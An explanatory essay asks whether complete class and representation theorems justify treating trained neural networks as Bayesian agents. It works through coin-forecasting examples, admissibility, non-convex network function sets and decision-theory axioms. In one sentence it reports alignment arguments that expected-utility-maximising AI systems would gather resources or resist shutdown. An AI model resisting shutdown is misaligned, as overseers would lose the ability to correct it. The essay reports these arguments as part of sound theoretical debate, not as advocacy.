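# Do complete class and representation theorems justify treating trained neural networks as Bayesian agents?

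## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to form beliefs and act under uncertainty. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each way the world might be and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good the possible outcomes would be, weighted by their probabilities. Two families of theorems support the theory. The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, applies to a way of deciding if no alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Representation theorems apply to preferences that obey certain axioms. In both cases, the conclusion is that the decisions or preferences can be described as Bayesian.

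Some writers on AI carry this over to neural networks. Their inference has three steps:

1. Capable systems are not dominated: no other way of deciding would do at least as well as theirs in every situation and better in some.
2. A Bayesian description fits any undominated system.
3. So one may model a capable trained network as a Bayesian agent.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth uses nearly this wording in *Some Existing Selection Theorems*, a survey of results about which kinds of agent a selection process favours. He reasons that if every non-Bayesian strategy is strictly dominated by some other strategy, selection should produce strategies that are at least approximately Bayesian. This requires that the range of possible strategies is rich enough, that the selection process can find the dominating ones, and that the theorem's assumptions fit the process, which often means finding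 something in it that works like a bet for money. The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks a version about advanced AI in *There are no coherence theorems*. According to that version, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will be representable as maximising expected utility, and alignment arguments go on from that to worries about systems that gather resources or resist shutdown.

### Forecasting a coin

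Suppose a coin has an unknown bias p, its long-run share of heads. A Bayesian forecaster begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the values of p before any toss. Take the uniform prior, which favours no value between 0 and 1. The coin then lands heads, heads, tails. The likelihood of p is the probability of that sequence if the bias is p, which is p × p × (1 − p). To apply Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. This gives the posterior, which has density 12p²(1 − p) and peaks at two thirds.

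To forecast the next toss, the forecaster averages over all the hypotheses. Each value of p comes with its own forecast, p itself, and the posterior supplies the weights. This average is the posterior predictive:

12 × ∫ p³(1 − p) dp = 12 × (1/4 − 1/5) = 0.6

Pierre-Simon Laplace found the general formula in the eighteenth century. After s heads in n tosses, the forecast for heads is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so two heads in three tosses give 3/5.

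Anyone can check two properties of Laplace's rule without knowing the prior. First, it treats the tosses as exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and tails, heads, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. Second, it has the martingale property, which means that the current forecast equals the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by the current probabilities for the next toss. The forecast now is 0.6. It will rise to 4/6 if the next toss is heads and fall to 3/6 if it is tails, and 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6. A forecaster who says 0.6 now but would move to 0.8 after heads and 0.5 after tails lacks this property. The weighted average of those two forecasts is 0.68, so this forecaster already expects to become more confident in heads and has no good reason to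 wait for the toss before raising the forecast.

The sum compares a forecast of the fourth toss with forecasts of the fifth, which is valid only because, before the fourth toss, the two are equally likely to be heads. In ordinary text the next word depends heavily on position, so even a flawless Bayesian would routinely break the equality. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that when the equality does hold, one can associate the predictor with a hidden quantity like the coin's bias, and with a posterior over it, even if nobody built such a quantity in.

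A loss is a number that measures how badly a forecast or action turned out. Under squared error, a forecast that gives heads probability q has a loss of (1 − q)² if the coin lands heads and q² if it lands tails. A decision rule is a function from what the forecaster observes to a prediction or an action. Its risk for a given state of the world, here a given bias of the coin, is its expected loss when that state is the true one.

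One rule is to forecast 0.5 every time. Its loss is always 0.25, so its risk is 0.25 at every bias. Another rule is to roll a fair die and forecast 0.6 on an even number and 0.4 on an odd one. Its risk is 0.26 at every bias. The constant rule dominates the die rule because its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one (here, in all of them).

No rule dominates the constant rule of always forecasting 0.5, because no other forecast has a risk as low as 0.25 when the coin is fair. Statisticians call such a rule admissible, even though this one learns nothing about the coin. A Bayes-optimal rule minimises risk averaged over the states, weighted by some prior. The constant rule is Bayes-optimal for a prior that puts all its weight on the coin being fair, and Laplace's rule is Bayes-optimal for the uniform prior. So a system can fit a Bayesian description perfectly and still ignore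 all evidence.

### What training does

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train one, takes a small random batch of examples, works out which way a slight change to each weight would lower the loss on that batch, moves all the weights a little in those directions, and repeats this with another batch. When training ends, the weights are fixed, and the network is an ordinary decision rule that takes in text and outputs a forecast of the next word.

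It can still adapt. Give a language model four English words with their French translations and then a fifth English word, and it will usually supply the French. This is in-context learning, adaptation to examples in the input with no change to the weights. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, set out why one might expect it to be Bayesian. Suppose each training sequence arises in two stages, a draw of a task from some distribution w and then a draw of data from that task, as if one picked a coin from a bag and tossed it. Suppose also that the score is log loss, which penalises the network by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next. Then the average loss of a predictor ρ splits into two parts:

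loss(ρ) = H(ξ) + D(ξ‖ρ)

Here ξ is the mixture of all the tasks, weighted by w. Its entropy, H(ξ), is the part of the loss no predictor can avoid. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(ξ‖ρ), measures how far ρ's probabilities are from ξ's, and it is zero only when the two agree. The best possible predictor therefore forecasts with ξ, which means using the posterior predictive with w as the prior. The divergence is the Bayes gap, the amount by which a trained predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal predictor.

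This derivation does not use dominance. A network at the exact minimum would be Bayes-optimal by definition, with the training distribution as its prior. It would usually also be undominated. Abram Demski (2018), in *Complete Class*, briefly proves that in finite problems nothing dominates a rule that is Bayes-optimal for a prior that rules out no state, since a dominating rule would have a lower average loss under that prior. The first two steps of the inference therefore hold at the minimum without Wald's theorem. Short of the minimum, neither is guaranteed. For example, the constant rule dominates the die rule even though the die rule comes within 0.01 of it at every bias. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach the minimum either. *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) makes the standard point that the loss of a deep network is non-convex, so training may settle somewhere worse,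 and its proof of Bayes-optimality assumes a network of unlimited capacity.

So the claim has to be that trained networks are approximately Bayesian, and its strength depends on what "approximately" means. Li and Teng prove that a Bayes gap of η bits adds at most order η to the total squared error of the forecasts over a sequence, averaged over tasks as training draws them. In a single task of prior weight w, the added error can be of order η/w. Their example is an ideal predictor altered only after one particular opening stretch of data, which turns up in one in ten thousand training sequences. After that opening, it guesses fifty-fifty for the next hundred items. This raises its average loss by at most 0.01 bits, but in a fully predictable task that always begins with that opening, it always makes those hundred blind guesses. Li and Teng built this predictor by hand, and their proof gives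 no reason to think gradient descent would find it. Still, alignment arguments are often about what a system does in rare circumstances, and a small average gap gives those arguments little support.

### Four meanings of "Bayesian"

People who call a network Bayesian may have any of four claims in mind.

The claim may be that training draws a network's weights from a posterior. As *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains, multiplying a prior on the weights by the likelihood of the training data yields a distribution over networks, with more probability for those that fit the data and were plausible beforehand. Gradient descent yields one network, and the claim is that a training run works roughly like a random draw from that distribution. The section "Gradient descent as sampling from a posterior over networks" covers the evidence for and against this.

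The claim may instead be that the finished network's forecasts match a posterior predictive. This version concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Some researchers treat it as a design goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a safer kind of AI that explains and predicts, recommends training a network to approximate the posterior predictive over scientific theories. The claim is easiest to test on tasks drawn from a known prior, because researchers can compute the right answer. Language models are harder to test because nobody knows their prior, so researchers check for exchangeability and the martingale property instead. But a transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, reads each item together with its position, as *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) points out, so its design doesn't guarantee that its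 forecasts are unaffected by order. The networks that perform well without Bayesian updating are also relevant here, because they show how much a network's forecasts can differ from a posterior predictive while it still performs well.

A stronger claim is that the network's internal states encode a posterior. Earlier work showed that an optimal agent can work by keeping track of its beliefs, but left open whether it has to. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses this question by turning prediction into betting. Suppose an agent must choose between a bet that wins with probability 0.8 and the opposite bet, which wins with probability 0.2. Always choosing the worse bet loses 75% of the achievable success, so an agent that loses at most 3% chooses the worse bet at most 4% of the time. Now suppose two histories call for opposite bets. If the agent's memory is in the same state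 after both, it will bet the same way and be wrong half the time on average, so an agent that performs well must have different memory states after the two histories.

That constrains the internal states of a capable system, even one that isn't exactly optimal. But it covers only the distinctions that the tasks reward, and a system can keep histories apart without storing a probability for every hypothesis. The known-prior experiments can test whether trained networks represent more than the tasks require, because they provide an exact posterior to look for.

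The last meaning is that the network's choices maximise expected utility. This requires a utility function as well as probabilities, so an excellent forecaster may not meet this condition, or may have few or no preferences. The experiments on whether language models choose like expected-utility maximisers test this claim, and the argument from coherence depends on it.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses small transformers whose forecasts approximate exact posterior predictions in controlled tasks, and warns that this does not show that gradient training is Bayesian updating over the weights. Conversely, even if training did draw a network from a posterior over weights, that network's forecasts need not match the posterior predictive, because the network is a single hypothesis and the posterior predictive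 averages over all of them.

### Descriptions and mechanisms

A pocket calculator that counts s heads in n coin tosses and computes (s + 1)/(n + 2) makes the same forecasts as someone who holds a uniform prior and integrates over every possible bias. "Bayesian with a uniform prior" is a correct as-if description of the calculator: it fits the behaviour and involves no claim about what the device computes inside. The calculator does no integral, but perhaps it encodes the posterior in a weak sense, since anyone who knows the formula can reconstruct the posterior from the two counts.

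The theorems behind the three-step inference mostly provide descriptions of this kind. Wentworth writes in his survey that, for this whole family of theorems, the only link between the Bayesian account and a system's low-level workings is "behavioral equivalence". He does list one result about a system's internals, the Gooder Regulator Theorem, but it also assumes that selection favours models that store as little information as possible. Jessica Taylor made a similar point in a comment on Demski's post. When two parties settle a dispute by Nash's bargaining solution, the outcome maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. She argued that the weights are a rationalisation after the fact and play no part in producing the outcome, and she thought the same criticism applied to Bayesianism. Demski replied that he basically agreed.

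Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell describe a Bayesian agent whose world model resembles a medium-sized computer program, built from small causal models that call one another. Most people instead picture an agent that lists every possible state of the world, goes through the entire list at each observation, and computes the utility of every action in every state. In Wentworth and Lorell's version, an observation usually affects only a few of the small models. Seeing a bird outside the window, for example, changes nothing in the part that deals with petrol prices. Choosing between two dishes at lunch requires only the difference in expected utility between them, so the agent doesn't have to use most of its world model. The agent may also store intermediate results for reuse, and these can become inconsistent with each other.

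This answers the objection that networks cannot be Bayesian because they obviously don't enumerate worlds, but it is not evidence that any particular network works the way Wentworth and Lorell imagine. Behaviour may not show how a network works either, since, as Wentworth notes, two agents can predict a loaded die identically when one reasons through a hidden bias and the other only through correlations among the rolls. An agent whose stored values are inconsistent will also sometimes act in ways no strict Bayesian would, and the more of this behaviour the word "Bayesian" is allowed to cover, the less it helps in predicting what the agent will do.

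The difference between description and mechanism matters most outside the tested range. Suppose a network agrees with Laplace's rule on every sequence of up to a hundred tosses. It may have learned to count, in which case it should still agree at a thousand, or it may have memorised a table of about five thousand entries, one for each combination of heads and tosses. The as-if description is equally accurate in both cases up to a hundred tosses, but if the network memorised the table, the description can't be relied on to predict its behaviour beyond that.

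## What the complete class theorem proves, in a two-coin problem

A box holds two bent coins. One lands heads with probability 0.2 and the other with probability 0.8. Someone takes out one of them, tosses it once, and asks a guesser which coin it is. The loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one, so a rule's risk is its probability of error, and every rule has two risks, one for each coin. Without randomising, the guesser has four possible rules:

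| Rule | Risk if it is the 0.2 coin | Risk if it is the 0.8 coin |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the toss (guess 0.8 on heads, 0.2 on tails) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Always guess 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Always guess 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Go against the toss | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Following the toss dominates going against it, but it doesn't dominate either rule that ignores the toss, because each of those rules is always right about one of the coins.

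Each rule can be plotted as a point, with its risk under the 0.2 coin on the horizontal axis and its risk under the 0.8 coin on the vertical axis. The four points are the corners of a rhombus, at (0, 1), (0.2, 0.2), (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.8). The guesser can also pick a rule at random. Following the toss half the time and guessing 0.8 otherwise has risks (0.6, 0.1), midway between (0.2, 0.2) and (1, 0). Such mixtures of the four rules reach every point on or inside the rhombus and none outside it. Statisticians call these points the risk set. The admissible rules lie along the two lower-left edges, from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.2) and from there to (1, 0), because from any other point in the set the guesser can lower one risk without raising the other.

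Let w be the prior weight on the 0.8 coin. A rule with risks (a, b) has average risk (1 − w)a + wb. Points with the same average risk lie on a straight line whose slope depends only on w. We can find the best rule for a given prior by starting with such a line below and to the left of the rhombus and sliding it upwards, without turning it, until it touches the rhombus. In this problem, the complete class theorem is the claim that every point on the two lower-left edges is among the first points touched for some slope.

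### The proof for finitely many states

The same argument works for any finite number k of states, as long as all risks are finite and the guesser may randomise. Demski's post gives a version of the proof, as does *Bayes with No Shame* (Polson and Zantedeschi, 2026), which studies how different standards of good prediction relate.

Each rule has a list of k risks, which is a point in k-dimensional space. The risk set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, because randomising between two rules gives every point on the segment. Take an admissible rule with risks r\*, and let Q be the set of all points that are lower than r\* in every coordinate. No rule has its risks in Q, since that rule would dominate the admissible one. So Q and the risk set are two convex sets that do not overlap, and a flat surface (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane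 in general) must separate them. In algebra, there are weights π₁, …, πₖ, not all zero, and a number c such that

π₁q₁ + … + πₖqₖ ≤ c ≤ π₁r₁ + … + πₖrₖ

for every point q in Q and every point r in the risk set.

None of the weights can be negative. Q extends downwards without limit in every coordinate, so if some πⱼ were negative, a sufficiently negative qⱼ would push the left-hand sum above c. Q also contains points arbitrarily close to r\*, so the weighted sum for r\* is at most c. Because r\* is also in the risk set, its sum is at least c. The sum therefore equals c, and no rule has a lower one. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into prior probabilities, under which the admissible rule is Bayes-optimal.

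The proof works whether or not the guesser has beliefs about the coins. The prior is the slope of a surface that touches the risk set at the point representing the guesser's strategy.

Some of the prior's weights may be zero. Demski at first stated the theorem with a prior that gives every state a positive weight, and Jessica Taylor replied with a counterexample. A forecaster, scored by squared error, always gives probability zero to a coin landing heads. If the coin lands tails, this forecast has no loss and every other forecast has some, so nothing dominates it. But anyone who gave heads a positive prior probability would forecast a number above zero. Demski accepted the correction, though he suspected that his original statement might hold when there are finitely many actions. It does hold in that case, because the risk set is then a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and every undominated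 point of a polytope minimises some weighted sum with all weights positive. In the two-coin problem, for instance, always guessing 0.8 is optimal at w = 0.9 as well as at w = 1.

### One rule, many priors

Following the toss has average risk 0.2 whatever the prior. Always guessing 0.8 has average risk 1 − w, and always guessing 0.2 has average risk w, so following the toss is Bayes-optimal for every w from 0.2 to 0.8. Bayes' rule gives the same range. Heads multiplies the odds on the 0.8 coin by four and tails divides them by four, so anyone who starts with odds between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1 will guess 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails.

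Guessers who start at 0.25 and 0.75 therefore behave identically in this problem, but they would name different coins if they had to guess before the toss. So an observer who sees how a system behaves in just one problem can recover only a range of priors, and different priors in that range lead to different predictions about the next problem.

Doubling the loss from failing to recognise the 0.8 coin changes which rules are optimal in exactly the same way as doubling the prior odds on that coin, so the same choices could come from different beliefs combined with different losses. The theorem takes the loss as given, which is reasonable for a forecaster whose training loss is known, but less so for a system whose goals are in question.

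### The approximate version

Training rarely ends exactly at an undominated rule, so a theorem about trained networks has to allow for small errors. Suppose no rule lowers the risk by more than e in every state at once. If we shift Q down by e in each coordinate, it contains only points that improve on r\* by more than e everywhere, so it still doesn't overlap the risk set. The rest of the proof is the same except for an extra e at the end. So some prior makes the rule optimal to within e.

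For example, a guesser who follows the toss but misreads it one time in twenty has risks (0.23, 0.23). Another rule can lower both risks by at most 0.03, and with even prior odds the guesser's average risk is 0.03 above the minimum. Conversely, Duanmu and Roy (2016) show in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that a rule within e of optimal for some prior cannot be improved by more than e in every state, because such an improvement would lower its average risk under that prior by more than e.

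This condition is very easy to meet, although it sounds like what the argument about neural networks needs. Losses in these problems can't fall below zero, so any rule whose risk is below e in even one state qualifies. A network that is nearly perfect on one easy task is approximately Bayes-optimal by this standard, however badly it does on all the others, because the prior can put all its weight on that task.

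### When rules cannot be mixed

The proof also needs the risk set to be convex. Suppose the guesser has only three rules. Always guessing 0.8 has risks (1, 0), and always guessing 0.2 has risks (0, 1). The third is a noisy rule that follows the toss with probability 5/12 and otherwise goes against it, with risks (0.55, 0.55). None of the three dominates another. But for any prior, at least one of the constant rules has an average risk of 0.5 or less, so no prior makes the noisy rule optimal. If the guesser could choose between the constant rules by tossing a fair coin, the risks would be (0.5, 0.5), and the noisy rule would no longer be admissible.

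Excluding mixtures can lead to a larger loss than in this example. Demski considers three actions and two possible worlds. One action is worth 2 in both worlds, another is worth 1 in the first and 10 in the second, and the third is worth 10 in the first and 1 in the second. No Bayesian would take the action worth 2. Neither of the other actions dominates it, but an even mixture of them does, because the mixture is worth 5.5 in each world.

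Trained networks come from a set that generally lacks the shape the theorem requires. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) shows that the set of functions that networks of one fixed architecture can compute is not convex for any activation function in common use (the non-linear step applied at each unit). For many activation functions, including the popular ReLU, the set remains non-convex even after one adds all functions within any fixed distance of it. Under a convex loss such as squared error, averaging two forecasts does at least as well as randomising between them, so a set of forecasters that contained all its own averages would be good enough for the theorem. A network twice as wide can easily compute the average of two networks, but often no network of the original size can.

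A non-convex set of functions doesn't prove that the risks have the wrong shape, but Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, found a case in which they do. They studied linear networks, which have no non-linear steps, trained on several regression tasks that share a hidden layer but have separate outputs. The usual training objective is a weighted sum of the task losses, so the tasks correspond to states and the weights to a prior. When the hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach the minimum loss on every task at once, and every weighting leads to the same result. With fewer units, improving on one task can mean doing worse on another. The attainable losses then form several curved surfaces, and an undominated network's losses can lie in a valley where surfaces meet. In their three-task example with a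 single hidden unit, the network in the valley performs evenly across the tasks, and no weighting of the losses makes it optimal. Randomising between networks removes the problem, as it does for the guesser.

Hu and colleagues note that enough width also removes it for non-linear networks. Language models keep improving as developers make them larger, so existing ones presumably have not reached the minimum loss on every task. A network of limited size that is undominated among the available networks therefore need not be Bayes-optimal for any prior. A network that minimises the average training loss among networks of its size is optimal for the training weights, but only compared with those networks.

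The theorem also ignores how much computation a rule requires. In *On Experiments*, Van Rooyen (2025) states the finite theorem in its strongest form: picking an admissible algorithm is equivalent to picking a prior and minimising average risk under it. He adds that admissible algorithms may be hard to implement, a difficulty his mathematical language ignores, and concludes that inadmissible algorithms are worth studying too. A developer with a fixed amount of computing power may sensibly use a dominated rule if the rule that dominates it takes too much computation to run.

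### Undominated rules can be bad

Suppose a forecaster sees two tosses of a coin of unknown bias and must give a probability of heads on the third, scored by log loss (with natural logarithms). Always forecasting 0.5 has a risk of 0.693 at every bias. This forecast is admissible, as it was under squared error.

Another rule forecasts (heads + 1/2)/(n + 1), where n is the number of tosses seen. It is Bayes-optimal under the Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to biases near 0 and 1. After two tosses, it forecasts 1/6, 1/2 or 5/6 for zero, one or two heads. Its risk is about 0.84 for a fair coin, well above the constant rule's, and about 0.42 for a coin with a bias of 0.9. The two rules have equal risk at biases of roughly 0.26 and 0.74. Between those values, the constant rule does better even though it ignores the data.

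With more data, the Jeffreys forecast can do much better than the constant rule. Polson and Zantedeschi simulated it for a coin of bias 0.3. Its average loss was 0.694 after five tosses, 0.658 after ten and 0.616 after a hundred, close to the 0.611 that someone who knew the bias would incur. The constant rule's loss stays at 0.693 however many tosses there are. The constant rule remains admissible because the Jeffreys forecast is still very slightly worse when the coin is exactly fair.

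Polson and Zantedeschi give a starker case. Always forecasting 0.3 is admissible, and it is Bayes-optimal for a prior that puts all its probability on a bias of 0.3. If the bias is really 0.7, the risk is 0.95 against an attainable 0.61, and more data never narrows the gap because the forecast never changes. Admissibility therefore guarantees very little competence. Someone who infers a useful prior from a network's good performance needs evidence of that performance, because admissibility doesn't establish it.

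A forecaster can also have a property that looks Bayesian without being admissible. One that always forecasts the observed frequency of heads has the martingale property under its own forecasts. After two heads in three tosses, it forecasts 2/3. Its next forecast will be 3/4 after heads and 1/2 after tails, so its expected next forecast is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Polson and Zantedeschi prove that the Jeffreys forecast nevertheless dominates this rule under log loss, at every bias strictly between 0 and 1. If all the tosses so far have been heads, the rule gives tails probability zero, and its loss is infinite if tails comes up. This has a positive probability at each of these biases, so the rule's risk is infinite.

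The result depends on a loss without an upper limit. When Polson and Zantedeschi kept the forecasts a millionth away from 0 and 1, the observed frequency had an average loss of 1.286 after five tosses at bias 0.3, compared with 0.694 for the Jeffreys forecast. By fifty tosses, the two losses were equal to three decimal places. Still, the example shows that a martingale test can miss a prior that is absurd for ordinary coins. After one head, the observed-frequency forecaster is certain of heads for ever, just like a Bayesian who believes that every coin has two heads or two tails. The forecasts are consistent with each other despite that prior.

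### Infinitely many states

With infinitely many states, an admissible rule may not be Bayes-optimal for any prior. Duanmu and Roy survey the conditions under which admissibility and Bayes-optimality remain linked. Wald's versions of the theorem required the risks to vary continuously and the sets of states and rules to be compact, which roughly means that each set is bounded and contains its own limits. Under similar but weaker conditions, every admissible rule is either Bayes-optimal or a limit of Bayes-optimal rules.

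If limits are missing, there may be no admissible rule. In Duanmu and Roy's example, one picks any number above 0 and up to 1, and the loss is that number. Halving the number always lowers the loss, so no choice is admissible. Networks can have a related problem. Petersen and colleagues prove that the set of functions available to a fixed architecture usually doesn't contain all its limits, so for some targets there is no best network. Any sequence of networks whose error approaches the greatest lower bound on the error for such a target must have weights that grow without bound.

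The standard example of a limit is estimating a mean. A single observation x comes from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance 1, and the loss is squared error. If the prior is normal with mean zero and variance K, the optimal estimate is x × K/(K + 1), which pulls x towards zero. As K grows, the estimate approaches x. Reporting x is admissible, but no prior makes it optimal, because a probability distribution can't be spread equally over the whole number line.

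If we estimate d unrelated means at once, with one observation for each, and add the squared errors together, reporting the observations has risk d whatever the means are. In the 1950s Charles Stein showed that with three or more means another rule dominates it. A later rule of this kind multiplies every observation by 1 − (d − 2)/S, where S is the sum of the squared observations. With ten means, its risk is 2 when all the means are zero and stays below 10 everywhere else, while reporting the observations always has risk 10. So with three or more means, every estimate in the sequence with finite K is admissible, but the rule they converge to, reporting the observations, is not. A limit of Bayes-optimal rules can therefore be a rule that nobody should use if they care only about total error.

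Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021), in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals*, recover an exact match by allowing priors to include infinitesimal weights, which are greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A rule is then admissible exactly when it is optimal, among ordinary rules, for some prior that gives every state at least an infinitesimal weight. This covers Taylor's example, because with an infinitesimal weight on heads, forecasting zero is better than forecasting any ordinary number above zero. The theorem doesn't require compactness or continuity, but it still requires the set of rules to be convex, so it doesn't help with networks of a fixed size.

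Being Bayes-optimal for a proper prior doesn't guarantee good worst-case performance either. Coulson and Wells (2026), in *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, return to the problem of estimating several means. A Bayesian neural network starts with a probability distribution over its weights, which implies a distribution over its outputs. They use the output distribution of a ReLU network as the prior for the means. When the spread of the weights is fixed in advance, the estimate is not minimax, meaning that its worst-case risk is higher than necessary. Reporting the observations as the estimates achieves the lowest possible worst-case risk, which is d. The network's prior makes very large means too improbable, so the estimate pulls large observations too far towards zero. Coulson and Wells then put a further prior on the variance of the network's output, which gives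 a rule that is both admissible and minimax when there are at least five means. They prove corresponding minimax results for forecasting a whole distribution instead of estimating the means.

These theorems are about ideal Bayesian calculations with a network as the prior, and they don't show that gradient descent produces such rules. But Coulson and Wells point out that if a transformer is trained to imitate Bayesian prediction on tasks drawn from a chosen prior, and the imitation succeeds, the transformer takes on the weaknesses of that prior.

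### The theorem as a foundation for Bayesianism

Demski values the complete class theorem because it supports Bayesian decisions on the basis of their results. The better-known arguments rely on exploitation. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, and a money pump is a series of trades that takes money from someone with circular preferences. Demski objects that both depend on hypothetical games. Believing something isn't the same as being willing to bet on it, and the money pump assumes that the victim won't notice what is happening. In his view, consistency with a thought experiment gives no purely consequentialist reason to decide differently in real situations. The complete class argument instead shows that an agent whose rule isn't Bayesian could use another rule that does at least as well in every state and better in some.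 Whether this makes it a "coherence theorem" is a separate dispute, which matters for the argument about advanced AI.

A foundation for probability shouldn't assume probabilities, but the two-coin problem assumes two, 0.2 and 0.8. Demski proposes to remove them by having each state specify the observation as well as the coin. There are then four states: the 0.2 coin landing heads, the 0.2 coin landing tails, and the same two for the 0.8 coin. He considers this change harmless because the original theorem already covers it.

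In the four-state version, though, going against the toss is right when the 0.2 coin lands heads and when the 0.8 coin lands tails. Following the toss is wrong in exactly those states, so it no longer dominates. None of the four rules dominates another, and going against the toss is Bayes-optimal for a prior under which heads is a sign of the 0.2 coin. The theorem still holds, but it now gives the guesser no reason to drop even the worst rule in the table, because the original argument against that rule depended entirely on the known chances of heads.

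The probabilities used in randomising are harder to remove. Demski sketches a way to put the coin flips into the description of the world and to derive the numerical losses from rankings of the options. Taylor questioned his use of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for that derivation, because the theorem starts from preferences over lotteries, which already involve probabilities. Demski replied that he drops the assumption at a later step and that the full write-up was a work in progress. The post covers only finite problems, and he says the case for Bayesianism is weaker for infinite ones.

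Even if the sketch succeeds, the theorem supports having some prior but doesn't show which one to choose. Demski acknowledges this and expects other considerations to lead realistic agents towards priors that spread probability widely. The commenter cousin_it noticed the same gap in the problem of merging two agents. If the merged agent wastes no opportunity to benefit both, it acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of their utilities, but the theory doesn't determine the weights.

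### What counts as a state for a trained network

The states in the guessing problem are the two coins. For a trained network, someone has to choose the states, and that choice affects how strong a conclusion the theorem supports.

Suppose a developer trains and judges networks on a single distribution of text. Then there is only one state, and a network's risk is a single number, its expected loss. One network dominates another if its loss is lower, and the prior puts all its weight on that one state. In this setting, the theorem means only that the best network has the lowest loss. The earlier result that the lowest loss on a mixture of tasks requires the posterior predictive doesn't depend on the theorem.

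At the other extreme, one could treat every possible text of a given length as a state. A forecaster's probabilities for these texts add up to 1, so raising one text's probability means lowering another's, and under log loss no forecaster dominates a different one. An untrained network with random weights is therefore as admissible as the trained network. Each is Bayes-optimal for a prior equal to its own forecasts, so any forecaster can be described as Bayesian, and the description gives no information about what training achieved.

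Dominance separates good networks from bad ones in the middle case, where the states are tasks or sources of text, each with its own distribution, like the coins. But gradient descent doesn't compare networks task by task. It lowers a single average, weighted by how often each task appears in the training data. Developers come closer to the theorem's comparison when they choose among finished models on a wide range of benchmarks, since they may discard a model that is worse than some rival on all of them. But they choose from a short list, so they can end up keeping a model like the noisy guesser with risks (0.55, 0.55), which isn't optimal under any prior even though no available alternative dominates it.

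## What the theorems about preferences and bets prove

The complete class theorem takes the loss as given, so it is of little help with a system whose goals are unknown. For such systems, people turn to representation theorems, which state that behaviour satisfies certain axioms if and only if some probability, utility function or both can describe it. The classic theorems differ in what they assume, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains. Bruno de Finetti's theorem takes money as the measure of utility and derives probabilities, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's takes probabilities as given and derives utilities. Leonard Savage's theorem derives both, as does a later one by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker.

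| Theorem | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries with known chances | A utility function |
| Savage | Preferences over acts whose outcomes depend on an unknown state | One probability function and a utility function |
| Jeffrey and Bolker | Preferences over propositions, including propositions about one's own acts | Many matching pairs of probabilities and desirabilities |
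| De Finetti | Stated probabilities, treated as prices for bets | A probability function that agrees with them |

### Lotteries, acts and propositions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach with an example of three holidays. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To find out how much better Bangkok is than Amsterdam for them, we offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the chances. If a 3/4 chance of Cardiff makes the lottery exactly as attractive as Bangkok, then Bangkok has utility 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

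This works if the preferences obey four axioms. Completeness requires the person to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers C to B and B to A also prefers C to A. Under continuity, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, replacing A with B inside a larger lottery never makes that lottery worse, whatever else it offers. The theorem is that preferences over all mixtures of the outcomes satisfy these axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Only the zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary.

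Independence rules out choices that many people make. In a draw with a hundred tickets, suppose option one pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest, while option two pays $2,400 on every ticket. Many people choose option two. If tickets 35 to 100 instead pay nothing under both options, many of the same people switch to option one. Independence forbids the switch, because the options differ only on tickets 1 to 34, and each option's payouts on those tickets haven't changed. No utility function over the prizes fits both choices. This is the Allais paradox, and people disagree about whether to reject the choices or the axiom.

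Most decisions don't come with known chances. A mountaineer deciding whether to climb has to judge the weather for herself. In Savage's theory, the options are therefore acts, and an act is a function from states of the world to outcomes. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for instance, yields a miserable walk if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. Savage has six axioms:

- Preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
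- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, what that outcome is doesn't affect the preference between them.
- The ranking of outcomes is the same in every state the person considers possible.
- Which of two events a person would rather stake a prize on doesn't depend on the prize.
- The person is not indifferent between all acts.
- If one act is better than another, it is possible to divide the states so finely that changing the outcome in any single part would not reverse the preference.

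The fourth axiom lets us infer a person's beliefs from their preferences. Someone who would rather win a prize on heads than on tails presumably considers heads more likely. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all six axioms acts as if maximising expected utility with a single probability function.

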